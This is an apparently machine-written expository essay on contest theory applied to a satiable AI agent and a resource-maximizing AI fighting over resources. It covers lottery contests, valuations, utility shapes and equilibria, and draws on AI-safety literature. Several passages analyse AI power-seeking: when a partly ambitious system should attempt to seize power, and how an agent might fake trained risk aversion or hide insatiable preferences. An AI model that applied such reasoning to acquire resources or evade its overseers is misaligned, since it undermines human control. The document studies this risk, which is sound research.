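# Contests between a satiable agent and an unbounded one: who spends, who concedes

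## The question and the concepts it needs

Contest theory, a branch of economics and game theory, studies situations in which rivals spend resources to win the same prize and do not get the spending back, win or lose. Examples include lawsuits, election campaigns, lobbying and wars. The models predict how much each rival will spend and when a rival with little to gain will spend nothing.

The same models apply to two artificial agents with different kinds of goal. A bounded agent, such as an AI system built to keep one power station running for a century, has a satiable goal, for which resources beyond some amount add little or nothing. A maximizer has an unbounded goal, for which every further unit of resources adds as much as the last. Suppose both want the same stock of resources and only one can have it. The bounded agent might concede, spending nothing and letting the maximizer take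 the stock. It might instead spend a little for some chance of keeping the stock, or spend much of what it owns on defense.

Each prediction has some support. The maximizer gains more from winning, so one would expect it to spend more, and a rival that expects to lose has reason to save its resources. But the bounded agent may own much more than its goal can use, and spending the surplus may barely set back that goal. And if losing the stock would put the whole goal at risk, even a modest goal could justify using a lot of resources to defend it.

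### Why the answer matters

The question bears on a long-standing argument about AI risk. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts this, so a harmless goal does not guarantee harmless behavior. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained that such systems seek resources because space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, credit the philosopher Nick Bostrom with refining this argument in 2012 into the "instrumental convergence" thesis that agents with very different final goals will probably pursue some of the same intermediate goals.

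The argument also applies to modest goals. An agent with a fixed target can use surplus material to check that it has met the target, to build spares and to guard them. How much material it will try to acquire depends on what it must give up to get it, and a rival forces it to give up more.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the argument into a mathematical model. Their agent acts in a universe of separate regions and may be indifferent to what happens in some of them. They proved that every optimal strategy exploits such a region if doing so recovers the resources it uses and yields resources that let the agent do strictly better elsewhere than it could without them. Both conditions are doubtful for a bounded agent facing a maximizer. The agent does not recover the effort it spends fighting a rival, and if it has already met its goal in full, it cannot do strictly better. Benson-Tilsen and Soares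 acknowledge that their model covers other agents only on the assumption that the first agent can predict the results of its actions in regions where others are present.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), additional options cannot lower the best expected result open to an agent if the old options remain available on the same terms. But they may not raise it either, and some resources are irrelevant or not worth what it takes to get them. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires and found, among other things, a bias toward choices that leave less to chance. Such a bias could lead an agent that already has enough to spend some resources protecting what it has.

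If bounded agents usually concede, resources will tend to end up with maximizers, and giving one system a modest goal will do little to restrain the others. If bounded agents instead defend themselves heavily, one with a modest goal may still acquire resources on a large scale, because it needs reserves to match its rivals.

### The parts of a contest

In a contest, people fight over who will own something, rather than trading things they securely own, as they do in much of economics. Corchón's *The theory of contests* lists the parts of a contest as the contenders, the actions they take before anyone receives the prize, the prize itself, a rule linking actions to chances of winning, and the cost of each action.

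Suppose a city will issue one license to run a ferry across its harbor. Two firms, North and South, lobby for the license, which is worth $80,000 to each. This is a contest because each firm pays its lobbyists whether or not it wins. The license is the prize, and the money spent on lobbying is effort, a term that covers any resources a player spends on winning or keeping a prize. Corchón's examples include legal fees, the cost of raising an army, and sabotage that weakens an opponent.

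The contest success function is the rule that turns both sides' efforts into each side's probability of winning. In a lottery contest, each side's probability equals its share of total effort, so if North spends $30,000 and South $10,000, North wins with probability 3/4. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a tutorial on games of resource allocation, describes the lottery rule as perhaps the most studied of its kind. In an all-pay auction, the higher spender wins for certain and both sides pay what they spent. With the same spending, North would therefore get the license, and could have got it for $10,001.

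A single formula connects the two rules. If the firms spend $x$ and $y$, North's probability of winning is

$$p = \frac{x^r}{x^r + y^r}$$

where the exponent $r$ sets how strongly the outcome depends on the difference in spending. With $r = 1$ this is the lottery contest, and North's chance is 75%. With $r = 2$ it is 90%, and with $r = 5$ it is above 99%. As Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, explain, the contest becomes an all-pay auction as the exponent grows without limit.

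Some authors read $p$ as a share of the prize rather than a chance of winning all of it. The two readings are equivalent for a player who values every unit equally and does not mind risk, but they differ for a bounded agent. If it needs only a tenth of a stock of resources, a guaranteed tenth satisfies it, whereas a one-in-ten chance of the whole stock leaves it with nothing nine times out of ten.

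### Equilibrium and mixed strategies

A firm's expected payoff is its probability of winning times the worth of the license, minus its effort. In the lottery contest, if North spends $30,000 and South spends $10,000, North's expected payoff is $60,000 − $30,000 = $30,000. If North cut its effort to $20,000, it would still win two times in three and its expected payoff would rise to about $33,300, so the original pair of efforts is unstable.

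An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. In the ferry lottery, it is an equilibrium for each firm to spend $20,000, which gives each an expected payoff of $20,000. If North alone raised its spending to $30,000, its expected payoff would fall to $18,000, and if it cut its spending to $10,000, the payoff would fall to about $16,700. An equilibrium need not be good for the players. Both firms would be better off spending $5,000 each, with the same even odds, but each would then have a reason to spend more.

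The all-pay auction has no equilibrium of this simple kind, as *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) shows for rivals who value the prize equally. If one firm spends more than the other, the loser has spent its money for nothing, and the winner could have won with less. If both spend the same positive amount, either can win outright by adding a dollar, unless both are already spending the full value of the license, in which case either would do better to drop out. If both spend nothing, either can take the prize with a single dollar.

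That leaves a mixed strategy, which chooses effort at random with set probabilities. Hillman and Samet found that two equal rivals each pick an amount between zero and the full value of the prize, with every amount equally likely. In the ferry example, an effort of $20,000 against such a rival wins the $80,000 prize one time in four. The expected winnings are $20,000, the same as the cost of the effort, so the expected payoff is zero. The same holds for $5,000 or $60,000, so neither North nor South can gain by favoring a particular amount. Randomizing also leaves no fixed bid for a rival to beat by one dollar.

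### Where the models come from

Gordon Tullock, an economist, started this line of work in 1967 with a paper on tariffs, monopoly and theft. Economists had treated monopoly profits as a transfer from customers to owners. According to Hillman and Long, Tullock argued that people also use up resources competing for these profits, much as thieves use time and tools to plan a burglary. Anne Krueger later gave this competition its usual name, rent seeking. A rent is a privileged benefit that a competitive market would not provide. Tullock's 1980 paper introduced the contest model that uses the lottery-ticket rule.

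Economists mainly wanted to know how much society wastes in this way. Hillman and Samet found that equal rivals in an all-pay auction together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth, however many of them there are. But Tullock had noticed that actual spending on political influence looked small compared with the sums at stake.

In *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, Hillman and Riley (1989) dropped the assumption that everyone values the prize equally. They found that unequal valuations discourage low-valuation contenders from taking part, and that the few who remain active spend little relative to the prize. A bounded agent facing a maximizer looks like a low-valuation contender, so the natural first guess is that it concedes. But whether the weaker side of a two-sided contest stays out depends on the contest success function, among other things.

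### The running example

The whole analysis can use one numerical example. The prize is an indivisible stock of 100 resource units, worth 100 to the maximizer and 10 to the bounded agent. Each unit of effort an agent spends reduces its payoff by one.

"Worth" has a precise meaning in these models. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) gives each player two separate numbers, the worth of the prize $v$ and the cost $c$ of a unit of effort. With effort $x$ and winning probability $p$, the expected payoff is

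$$U = v\,p - c\,x.$$

Dividing both terms by $c$ rescales the payoff without changing which effort is best, so a player's behavior depends only on the ratio $v/c$. This ratio, the player's valuation, is the gain from winning rather than losing divided by the player's cost per unit of effort. Here a unit of effort costs each player 1, so the valuations are 100 and 10. If effort cost the bounded agent a tenth as much, its valuation would rise to 100 and the two sides would be evenly matched, even though the bounded agent's goal had not changed.

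The figures already put a ceiling on the bounded agent's spending. Winning brings it 10, so an effort of more than 10 leaves it worse off than conceding, even if it wins for certain. Anyone who predicts that it will spend 40 or 60 units on defense must therefore change something in the example. The possible changes correspond to a series of modelling choices, which are easiest to make in this order:

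1. The valuations come first. The figures 100 and 10 are assumptions until someone derives them from the two goals, and the bounded agent's figure could be much higher if losing the prize endangers what it already has.
2. Next is the kind of contest. More spending may only buy better odds, or the bigger spender may win outright. In a war of attrition, both sides keep paying until one gives up.
3. The cost of effort depends on what else an agent could do with its resources. A bounded agent may hold idle resources, meaning resources beyond what its goal can use, and these may be cheap to spend.
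4. Timing and information can change the answer even when the valuations stay the same. One side may commit itself before the other moves, and neither may know how much its rival stands to gain.
5. The two sides may also have the option of a deal. A maximizer that would rather pay than fight could leave the bounded agent with enough for its goal, if both can trust the agreement and the resources allow a division.

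Evidence comes after these choices because the same behavior can fit one set of assumptions and contradict another. It is also hard to collect. Hillman and Long note that outsiders generally cannot observe what people spend to win political favors, and that the winners tend to credit their own effort and competence. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the prize and records every bid.

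## Working out what the prize is worth to each side

To derive a valuation from a goal, a modeller starts with the player's utility function $u$, which scores each outcome by how well it serves the goal. The valuation is then

$$v = \frac{u(\text{win}) - u(\text{lose})}{\text{utility cost of one unit of effort}}.$$

The answer comes out in units of effort.

### Why only the ratio affects behavior

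Rescaling a player's utility function, or adding a constant to it, leaves its best choice unchanged. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) conclude from this in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that a player can be strong either because it wants the prize badly or because effort lowers its utility only slightly. An observer cannot tell which from the player's behavior.

Suppose a bounded agent's utility runs from 0 to 1. Winning would raise it from 0.9 to 1, and each unit of effort lowers it by 0.01, so the prize is worth 0.1/0.01 = 10 units of effort to the agent. If its designers had scored the same goal from 0 to 100, winning would add 10 and each unit of effort would subtract 1, so the valuation would still be 10. A maximizer that counts its resources gains 100 from the same prize and loses 1 per unit of effort, so its valuation is 100. The maximizer therefore values the prize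 ten times as much, measured in effort. The raw gains, 0.1 and 100, differ by a factor of a thousand, but that ratio is meaningless because the two utility scales have no common unit.

For the same reason, a ceiling on utility does not limit the valuation. If each unit of effort reduced the bounded agent's utility by 0.0005 instead of 0.01, its gain of 0.1 would be worth 200 units of effort, twice the maximizer's figure, even though its utility still could not exceed 1.

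The top of the ratio needs as much care as the bottom, because rivals can value the same victory differently. In an example from Baye and colleagues, several producers and a consumer organization lobby over a public utility. A producer that wins gets the monopoly profits. If the consumers win, the price falls to the cost of supply, so they keep the money that would have become monopoly profits and gain from purchases that the high price would have prevented. If the profits are 80 and the extra gain is 20, each producer values winning at 80 and the consumers value it at 100.

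An agent's utility function alone may not be enough to determine its cost of effort. Economists infer utility from choices between gambles, and *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, warns against reading more into it. If an agent's eleventh dollar adds more utility than its 1,001st, we know which gambles it would accept but not how hard it would work for either dollar. People often work less for an extra dollar once they are rich because they dislike the work, and an AI system may have no such dislike. A modeller has to find out the cost of effort separately, unless effort uses up the same resources the agent is trying to win.

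### Three shapes of satiable goal

A linear maximizer has the utility function $u(w) = w$, where $w$ is the amount of resources it holds. Satiable goals can differ from this linear function in several ways.

The simplest satiable utility function is a hard cap, $u(w) = \min(w, K)$. Each unit adds one to utility until the agent holds $K$, and further units add nothing. Below the cap, the agent values additional units exactly as a maximizer does, as when it holds a thousand units, the cap is a million, and the prize is another 100.

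A second shape has diminishing returns and a ceiling that the agent approaches but never reaches:

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-aw}.$$

Forethought proposes training AI systems to value money and computing power roughly in this way, and uses $a = 0.01$ per dollar as its main example. At that value, 10 units give a utility of 0.095, 100 units give 0.632, 200 give 0.865 and 500 give 0.993. Each additional $1/a$ units, here 100, closes about 63% of the remaining distance to 1. Forethought also considers $a = 0.000001$. An agent with that curve is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001, so for a prize of 100 units it behaves almost exactly like a maximizer.

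In the third shape, one part of the goal satiates and another does not. An example is

$$u(w) = 99\,(1 - e^{-0.01w}) + 0.01w,$$

in which the first unit of resources is worth about 1 and the never-satiating part supplies only a hundredth of that.

The table gives the valuation of a 100-unit prize for each shape, assuming that every unit of effort lowers the agent's utility by as much as the first unit of resources raised it.

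| Units already held | Maximizer | Hard cap at 100 | Exponential, $a = 0.01$ | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| 90 | 100 | 10 | 25.7 | 26.4 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 8.6 | 9.5 |
| 500 | 100 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 0.003 | 1.0 |

If the cost of effort is fixed, the more a bounded agent has, the less it will do to get more. A fixed cost is a suitable assumption when effort takes something that extra resources cannot replace, such as time, but not when the agent fights using the same stock it is trying to enlarge.

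Schroyen and Treich (2016), in *The Power of Money*, identify two effects of wealth in a contest between players with diminishing returns. Wealth makes spending hurt less, and it makes a prize of money matter less. If the players spend money to win a non-monetary prize, such as prestige, only the first effect operates, so wealth raises a player's effort. If they win money through effort that wealth does not make easier, only the second operates, so wealth lowers effort. When both prize and effort are money, the two effects oppose each other, and for the exponential utility function they cancel exactly.

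The algebra is short. An exponential agent that holds $w$, spends $x$ and wins 100 units with probability $p$ has an expected utility of

$$1 - e^{-a(w-x)}\left[1 - p\,(1 - e^{-100a})\right].$$

The agent's existing wealth enters only through the factor $e^{-aw}$, which shrinks the distance from the ceiling by the same proportion whatever the agent does, so the best effort is the same for a rich agent as for a poor one. With $a = 0.01$, the agent would give up at most 38 units for an even chance of the prize, compared with 50 for a maximizer. For a certain win, both would give up anything short of 100. An agent very close to its ceiling can therefore compete for this prize almost as hard as an agent with no ceiling.

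The ceiling has a clear effect when the prize is large compared with $1/a$. For an even chance of a million units, the maximizer would give up at most 500,000 units and the exponential agent at most 69.

### Where 10 and 100 come from

The power station that must run for a century is one way to get the figures in the running example. Its agent counts the years it serves customers, up to a hundred. It already owns enough fuel for ninety years, at one unit per year, and the stock of 100 units would let it finish the century with ninety units left over. Each unit of effort in the contest uses a year's output that would otherwise go to customers.

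If the station spends $x$ units and loses, it provides $90 - x$ years of service. If it wins, it provides $100 - x$, because no amount of fuel can restore a year in which the customers had no power. Winning adds 10 years and each unit spent takes away one, so the station's valuation is 10. The maximizer starts with a stock $R$ and ends with $R - x$ if it loses or $R + 100 - x$ if it wins, so its gain and its valuation are both 100.

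The figure of 10 depends on those lost years being irreplaceable. Suppose the goal were a hundred years of service at any time, with no deadline. The station could then spend all ninety of its own units, win, and run for a hundred years on the prize. If a win were certain, it would spend everything it owned to gain ten years. The running example keeps the deadline, so each unit the agent spends reduces its payoff by one whether it wins or loses.

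### What the two sides are fighting over

Both valuations also change if the contest covers only part of the stock. Suppose someone sets aside the ten units that the station can use, and the two agents compete for the other ninety. The station gains nothing by winning, so its valuation is zero and it concedes, while the maximizer's valuation is 90. (The zero assumes a hard cap and an agent that is sure it has enough. An exponential agent would still see some value in the surplus.)

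Suppose the maximizer already has the ninety surplus units and tries to take the last ten. The station would get ten years of service from them and the maximizer would get ten units, so the sides are evenly matched. Although neither agent's goal has changed, it would be wrong here to predict that the bounded agent will give way because its goal is modest.

The ranking reverses if the station cannot run at all without those ten units, perhaps because they are coolant as well as fuel. Losing them would waste the ninety years of fuel it already owns. Winning is then worth a hundred years of operation to the station and still only ten units to the maximizer.

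| What the two sides fight over | Bounded agent's valuation | Maximizer's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| The ninety surplus units | 0 | 90 |
| The whole stock of 100 units | 10 | 100 |
| The ten needed units | 10 | 10 |
| Ten units without which the station cannot run | 100 | 10 |

In the last case the ratio probably understates how willing the station is to spend, at least on the first few units. If it loses, it shuts down and has no use for whatever it saved. Schroyen and Treich point to an earlier model by Skaperdas and Gan with this structure, in which the loser in effect dies. Both effects of wealth then increase effort, because a rich player can spend more easily and also has more to lose by dying. A bounded agent with large reserves would therefore fight harder than one with small reserves, whereas large reserves make it indifferent to a contest over surplus.

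Human needs such as hunger show the same pattern. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, says that almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal if that were the only way to eat, yet a meal is cheap and a person who has eaten stops looking for one. Hunger is satiable, but people value food very highly until they have eaten.

It matters whether the maximizer can take the surplus and leave the part the satiable agent needs. In the running example the maximizer cannot, because the prize is indivisible, so the two sides must fight over both parts together.

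### Whether one insatiable preference is enough

This analysis assumes that the bounded agent's goal really is bounded, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that many AI systems will have such goals. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare two human preferences. A diver whose equipment fails will fight for oxygen, but people with enough air do not stockpile it. The wish to make the world better has no such limit, so a person with both preferences is insatiable overall. An AI system with many preferences would likewise be insatiable if just one of them had no limit, and the more complicated its goals, the more likely that is. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even a satiable goal can use endless resources if the agent keeps trying to make more certain that it is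 met or to defend it.

The arithmetic is correct, because if utility is a sum of parts and one part always rises with resources, the sum does too. The unsatiated part also outweighs the satiable part at the margin sooner than one might guess. Suppose the exponential function also has a linear part, which makes each unit worth an extra millionth of what the first unit of resources was worth. The satiable part's marginal value falls so fast that the linear part's is higher once the agent holds about 1,400 units.

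Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) similarly concludes that if people become millions of times richer, nearly all of their extra resources will go to whichever preference diminishes most slowly, even if it was weak to begin with. That preference is hard to predict. Someone might want twice as many years of bliss twice as much, or collect galaxies for their own sake. Billionaires today could earn about $800 billion a year on their wealth without reducing it, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. Philanthropy does not yet get most of the money, but this does not show that their other wishes have a limit.

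Wanting more is a weak condition, however. An exponential agent also prefers more resources at every level, so it would take a free galaxy. In a contest the agent has to give up resources, so the size of the gain relative to the loss matters. Suppose the station's agent, besides counting years of service, gets a hundredth of a year's worth of utility from every unit it owns. This makes it insatiable, but its valuation rises only to about 10.9, because winning the stock brings it 11 instead of 10 and each unit of effort takes away 1.01. A small insatiable part of the goal hardly matters as long as fighting uses resources that the satiable part still needs.

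The result is different if the agent's needs are already met and it can fight with resources it would not otherwise use. The mixture in the first table gains only about 1 from the prize when it holds 1,000 units. But if its effort comes out of that same stock, each unit of effort lowers its utility by only about 0.01, so its valuation of the prize is about 100. The weight of the insatiable part cancels because it appears in both the gain and the loss. An agent with a millionth of a preference for more would, once rich enough, value the prize as a pure maximizer does. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is therefore strongest for rich agents fighting over surplus, where a hard-capped agent would not fight.

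Even a rich agent may hold back if fighting endangers what it already has. Redwood Research considers an AI system whose motivation is 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Satisfying the easy part leaves the ambitious part driving the system's behavior, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares, but the satisfied part still gives the system a reason to avoid being caught. If the two parts make up 0.9 and 0.1 of the system's utility, and an attempt to seize power satisfies both if it succeeds and forfeits both if it fails, then not trying guarantees 0.9. The system should therefore try only if its chance of success exceeds 90%. If failure forfeited nothing, any chance of success would justify the attempt.

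The claim that complicated goals will usually contain an unlimited part is harder to assess. If an agent had twenty preferences and each had an independent 90% chance of being satiable, all twenty would be satiable only about 12% of the time. But training may not produce preferences independently. Forethought's paper on risk aversion conjectures that teaching a system to treat resources as having diminishing value would shape all its goals at once. A rational system that wanted paperclips without limit and knew that each unit of resources makes one paperclip could pass such training only by faking the behavior. The ceiling may also apply to the total instead of to each part. If an agent adds up everything it wants and then puts the sum through the exponential function, its utility stays below 1 even if several parts have no limit. Under plain addition, the total is satiable only if every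 part is, but nobody has shown that the preferences of AI systems combine that way.

### How to tell which shape an agent has

A modeller can gather some of the evidence from the agent's situation, without a theory of its mind. This includes how much the goal requires, how much of that the agent has already secured, whether the rest depends on anything in the contested stock, and what the agent gives up by fighting. For the power station, these facts are enough to determine the valuation.

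The shape of the goal shows in choices between sure amounts and gambles. The standard method looks for the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent finds exactly as good as a given gamble. For an even chance of 100 units, the shapes discussed above give these answers:

| | Holding nothing | Holding 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 50 | 50 |
| Hard cap at 100 | 50 | no preference |
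| Exponential, $a = 0.01$ | 38 | 38 |
| Mixture | 38 | 50 |

A test on a poor agent does not distinguish the hard cap from the maximizer, or the mixture from the pure exponential. The same test on a rich agent separates the hard cap and the exponential, but the mixture looks like a maximizer. Both tests are needed to identify all four. Detecting a very weak insatiable part also requires very large stakes. If each unit contributes a millionth of what the first was worth, the linear part adds 0.1 to a ceiling of 100 when the prize is 100,000 units, and 1,000 when the prize is a billion units.

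Experimenters cannot offer enormous prizes, so they have to rely on behavior at low stakes carrying over to high ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to choose cautiously at low stakes, then described gambles to it that were up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. With the best methods, the share of cautious choices at astronomical stakes rose from 2% to around 70%. Almost a third of the choices still differed from those of an agent with the intended ceiling.

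An agent can also make mostly correct choices without having the intended curve. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models on written descriptions of an agent with the exponential function and $a = 0.01$. Such an agent should prefer an even chance of $100 to a sure $37, but prefer a sure $39 to the gamble. The researchers included questions close to this point of indifference, and one model that had otherwise learned the character well was too cautious on all of them. In the models that learned best, the training carried over strongly to hours of computing time, but more weakly to another person's money and to lives saved. A curve measured in dollars may therefore be wrong for a contest over computing power.

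Models without special training look more like maximizers, though imperfect ones. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found that recent models mostly choose the option with the higher expected amount, as if the amount were the utility. The four frontier models they tested became more cautious as the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million. At the top of that range, they valued an even chance of $5 million or $15 million at 8% to 24% below its average of $10 million. An agent with the exponential function and $a = 0.01$ would value it at $5 million plus about $69, almost 50% below the average. These models show some diminishing returns, but their utility doesn't come close to leveling off at a few hundred dollars.

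Mikaelson and colleagues caution that someone who prefers a small sure sum to a slim chance of a fortune may dislike risk, or may have no use for a fortune. The distinction matters when effort can make winning nearly certain, because the first person would work hard for the fortune and the second would not. A modeller can separate these explanations by removing the risk and asking what the agent would give up for a guaranteed surplus. The stated consequences of a choice also matter. When a low outcome triggered a stated disaster, such as the closure of a bridge, some models treated the threshold as a line that must not be crossed, however the question was worded. A modeller who wants to know how an agent would defend something it needs should therefore ask about that need directly.

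The hardest preference to detect is an insatiable one that the agent has reason to hide. Redwood Research proposes finding a reward that the system likes about as much as a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most. This shows how much it takes to nearly satisfy the agent's preferences for cheap outcomes, but it doesn't measure preferences for expensive ones, since none are on offer. An agent may also doubt that the experimenters will keep their word, or worry that an honest answer would make them trust it less. In two trials that accompanied the proposal, Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, generally denied having preferences of its own. It reluctantly chose a donation to charity in one trial and declined to choose in the other.

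## Solving a contest in which more spending buys better odds

With the valuations set at 100 and 10, the next step is to choose the rule that decides who wins. In many conflicts, spending more improves a side's chances but doesn't guarantee a win. For example, hiring a better lawyer helps in a lawsuit, but the side that does so sometimes still loses.

The lottery contest, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, is the simplest model of such a conflict. Under this model, the bounded agent in the running example neither concedes nor mounts a serious defense. It spends 0.83 units to the maximizer's 8.26 and wins about one time in eleven.

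### Finding the equilibrium

Let $V$ be the maximizer's valuation and $x$ its effort, and let $v$ and $y$ be the same quantities for the bounded agent. Their expected payoffs, in units of effort, are

$$U_M = V\,\frac{x}{x+y} - x, \qquad U_B = v\,\frac{y}{x+y} - y.$$

Each side should raise its effort until one more unit adds exactly as much to its expected winnings as it costs. A small increase in $x$ raises the maximizer's chance of winning at the rate $y/(x+y)^2$, and the bounded agent's rate is $x/(x+y)^2$. The two conditions are therefore

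$$\frac{V y}{(x+y)^2} = 1, \qquad \frac{v x}{(x+y)^2} = 1.$$

Each left-hand side falls as that player's own effort rises, so these conditions pick out the best effort and not the worst. Together they give $Vy = vx$, which means that the efforts stand in the same ratio as the valuations. Substituting $y = vx/V$ into the first condition gives

$$x = \frac{V^2 v}{(V+v)^2}, \qquad y = \frac{V v^2}{(V+v)^2}.$$

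The maximizer wins with probability $V/(V+v)$ and the bounded agent with probability $v/(V+v)$. Subtracting effort from expected winnings leaves payoffs of $V^3/(V+v)^2$ and $v^3/(V+v)^2$.

| | Maximizer | Bounded agent |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | 100 | 10 |
| Effort | 8.26 | 0.83 |
| Chance of winning | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| Expected winnings | 90.9 | 0.91 |
| Expected payoff | 82.6 | 0.08 |

The bounded agent cannot improve on this by spending more or less. If it spent 2 units against the maximizer's 8.26, it would win 19.5% of the time, but its expected winnings of 1.95 would be less than the 2 units it spent. If it spent only 0.4, its payoff would fall to 0.06.

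The two sides spend the same fraction of their valuations, here 8.26%. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) shows that the fractions are equal for any pair of valuations, as long as a unit of effort is equally effective on both sides. A side that values the prize ten times as much therefore spends ten times as much.

The bounded agent competes even though it will probably lose, because a small effort returns more than it uses. Against a rival spending 8.26, a small effort $y$ wins with probability of about $y/8.26$. Winning is worth 10 to the bounded agent, so each unit of effort returns about $10/8.26 = 1.21$. The agent gains by spending something whenever its rival spends less than 10.

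If the maximizer spent 10 or more, the bounded agent would concede. But the maximizer could then have won the prize by spending almost nothing, so this is not an equilibrium when both sides choose at once (the argument does not apply to a maximizer that can commit first). Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) uses this reasoning to show that neither side ever submits in a two-player contest of this type.

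However, competing gives the bounded agent a payoff of only 0.08, compared with 0 for conceding. If entering the contest also required spending a fixed 0.1 units up front, perhaps to set up a defense, the bounded agent would have to stay out at least some of the time. The prediction that it spends very little is therefore more reliable than the prediction that it always spends something.

### An unlimited goal does not mean unlimited spending

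In the lottery contest, a maximizer that values the prize at a million spends just under 10 units when the bounded agent values it at 10. The table keeps the bounded agent's valuation at 10 and changes the maximizer's.

| Maximizer's valuation | Maximizer's effort | Bounded agent's effort | Bounded agent's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.11 | 2.22 | 66.7% |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 50.0% |
| 20 | 4.44 | 2.22 | 33.3% |
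| 50 | 6.94 | 1.39 | 16.7% |
| 100 | 8.26 | 0.83 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.80 | 0.10 | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 10.00 | 0.0001 | 0.001% |

The limit comes from the bounded agent's condition, which rearranges to $(x+y)^2 = vx$. Since $x+y$ is at least $x$, $x^2 \le vx$, and so $x \le v$. As $V$ grows, the maximizer's effort approaches the bounded agent's valuation but never exceeds it. When the maximizer's spending nears 10, the bounded agent's effort approaches zero, so the maximizer is already almost certain to win and gains little by spending more.

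As the maximizer values the prize more, the bounded agent's effort rises and then falls. It peaks at 2.5, a quarter of the bounded agent's valuation, when the two sides value the prize equally. While the maximizer values the prize less than the bounded agent does, the bounded agent is more likely to win, and it defends harder as the maximizer's valuation rises. Once the maximizer values the prize more, further increases in its valuation make the bounded agent's effort less productive, so the bounded agent cuts back.

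The bounded agent therefore spends heavily on defense only if it values the prize highly. Against a maximizer that values the prize at 100, it would spend 40 units only if its own valuation were about 172.

### What changes when either side cares more

Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, worked out how the equilibrium responds to each player's valuation. Nti calls the player with the higher valuation the favorite and the other the underdog. Raising the underdog's valuation makes both players spend more. Raising the favorite's valuation makes the favorite spend more and the underdog less. A player's expected profit rises with its own valuation and falls with its rival's.

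In the running example, doubling the bounded agent's valuation to 20 raises its effort from 0.83 to 2.78 and the maximizer's from 8.26 to 13.89. Multiplying the maximizer's valuation by ten instead raises its effort only to 9.80. An accurate estimate of the bounded agent's valuation therefore matters more for predicting total effort than an accurate estimate of the maximizer's, even though the maximizer exerts most of the effort.

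Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues give the same explanation for the two responses: a side that will probably win responds to a keener rival with more effort, while a side that will probably lose starts to give up. In their survey, they also credit an earlier paper by Stein with the finding that both efforts rise with the higher of the two valuations. That cannot be right for a two-player lottery contest, because the bounded agent's effort falls from 2.5 to 0.83 as the maximizer's valuation rises from 10 to 100.

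Putting the power station's four pairs of valuations into the formulas shows how the outcome varies with what the two sides fight over.

| What the two sides fight over | Bounded agent's effort | Maximizer's effort | Bounded agent's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ninety surplus units | 0 | almost 0 | 0% |
| The whole stock of 100 units | 0.83 | 8.26 | 9.1% |
| The ten needed units | 2.50 | 2.50 | 50.0% |
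| Ten units without which the station cannot run | 8.26 | 0.83 | 90.9% |

The maximizer gets the surplus for the smallest amount it can spend, because nobody opposes it. In the last case, the station's effort is probably higher than 8.26, because losing would shut it down. Total spending is still low, because the maximizer gains only ten units by winning and does not spend much to get them.

### How much a lead in spending counts

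In the lottery contest, a side that spends ten times as much as its rival is ten times as likely to win as its rival. In other conflicts, the same lead in spending can give better or worse odds, depending on the exponent $r$ in the general formula $p = x^r/(x^r + y^r)$.

In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya interpret this decisiveness exponent as a measure of how much luck matters. Suppose each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. If both random factors follow an exponential distribution, which usually gives small values and occasionally a large one, the result is a lottery contest. Other distributions produce other exponents, and when the exponent is near zero, the outcome depends almost entirely on luck.

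The same method as before gives the equilibrium. Both sides still spend in proportion to their valuations, so

$$p = \frac{V^r}{V^r + v^r}, \qquad x = r\,p(1-p)\,V, \qquad y = r\,p(1-p)\,v.$$

For valuations of 100 and 10, the results are as follows.

| Exponent $r$ | Maximizer's effort | Bounded agent's effort | Bounded agent's chance | Maximizer's payoff | Bounded agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
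| 0.25 | 5.76 | 0.58 | 36.0% | 58.2 | 3.02 |
| 0.5 | 9.13 | 0.91 | 24.0% | 66.8 | 1.49 |
| 0.67 | 9.72 | 0.97 | 17.6% | 72.7 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 8.26 | 0.83 | 9.1% | 82.6 | 0.08 |
| 1.083 | 7.63 | 0.76 | 7.6% | 84.7 | 0.00 |

A higher exponent always helps the maximizer and hurts the bounded agent, but total effort first rises with the exponent and then falls. When luck decides most of the outcome, effort barely changes the odds, so both sides spend little. As effort starts to matter more, both spend more, but the contest also becomes more lopsided. Past some point neither side can change the result much, and total effort falls. *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (Sahm, 2022) shows that this pattern always holds and that the peak comes at a lower exponent when the valuations are further apart. In the running example, it comes at about 0.67.

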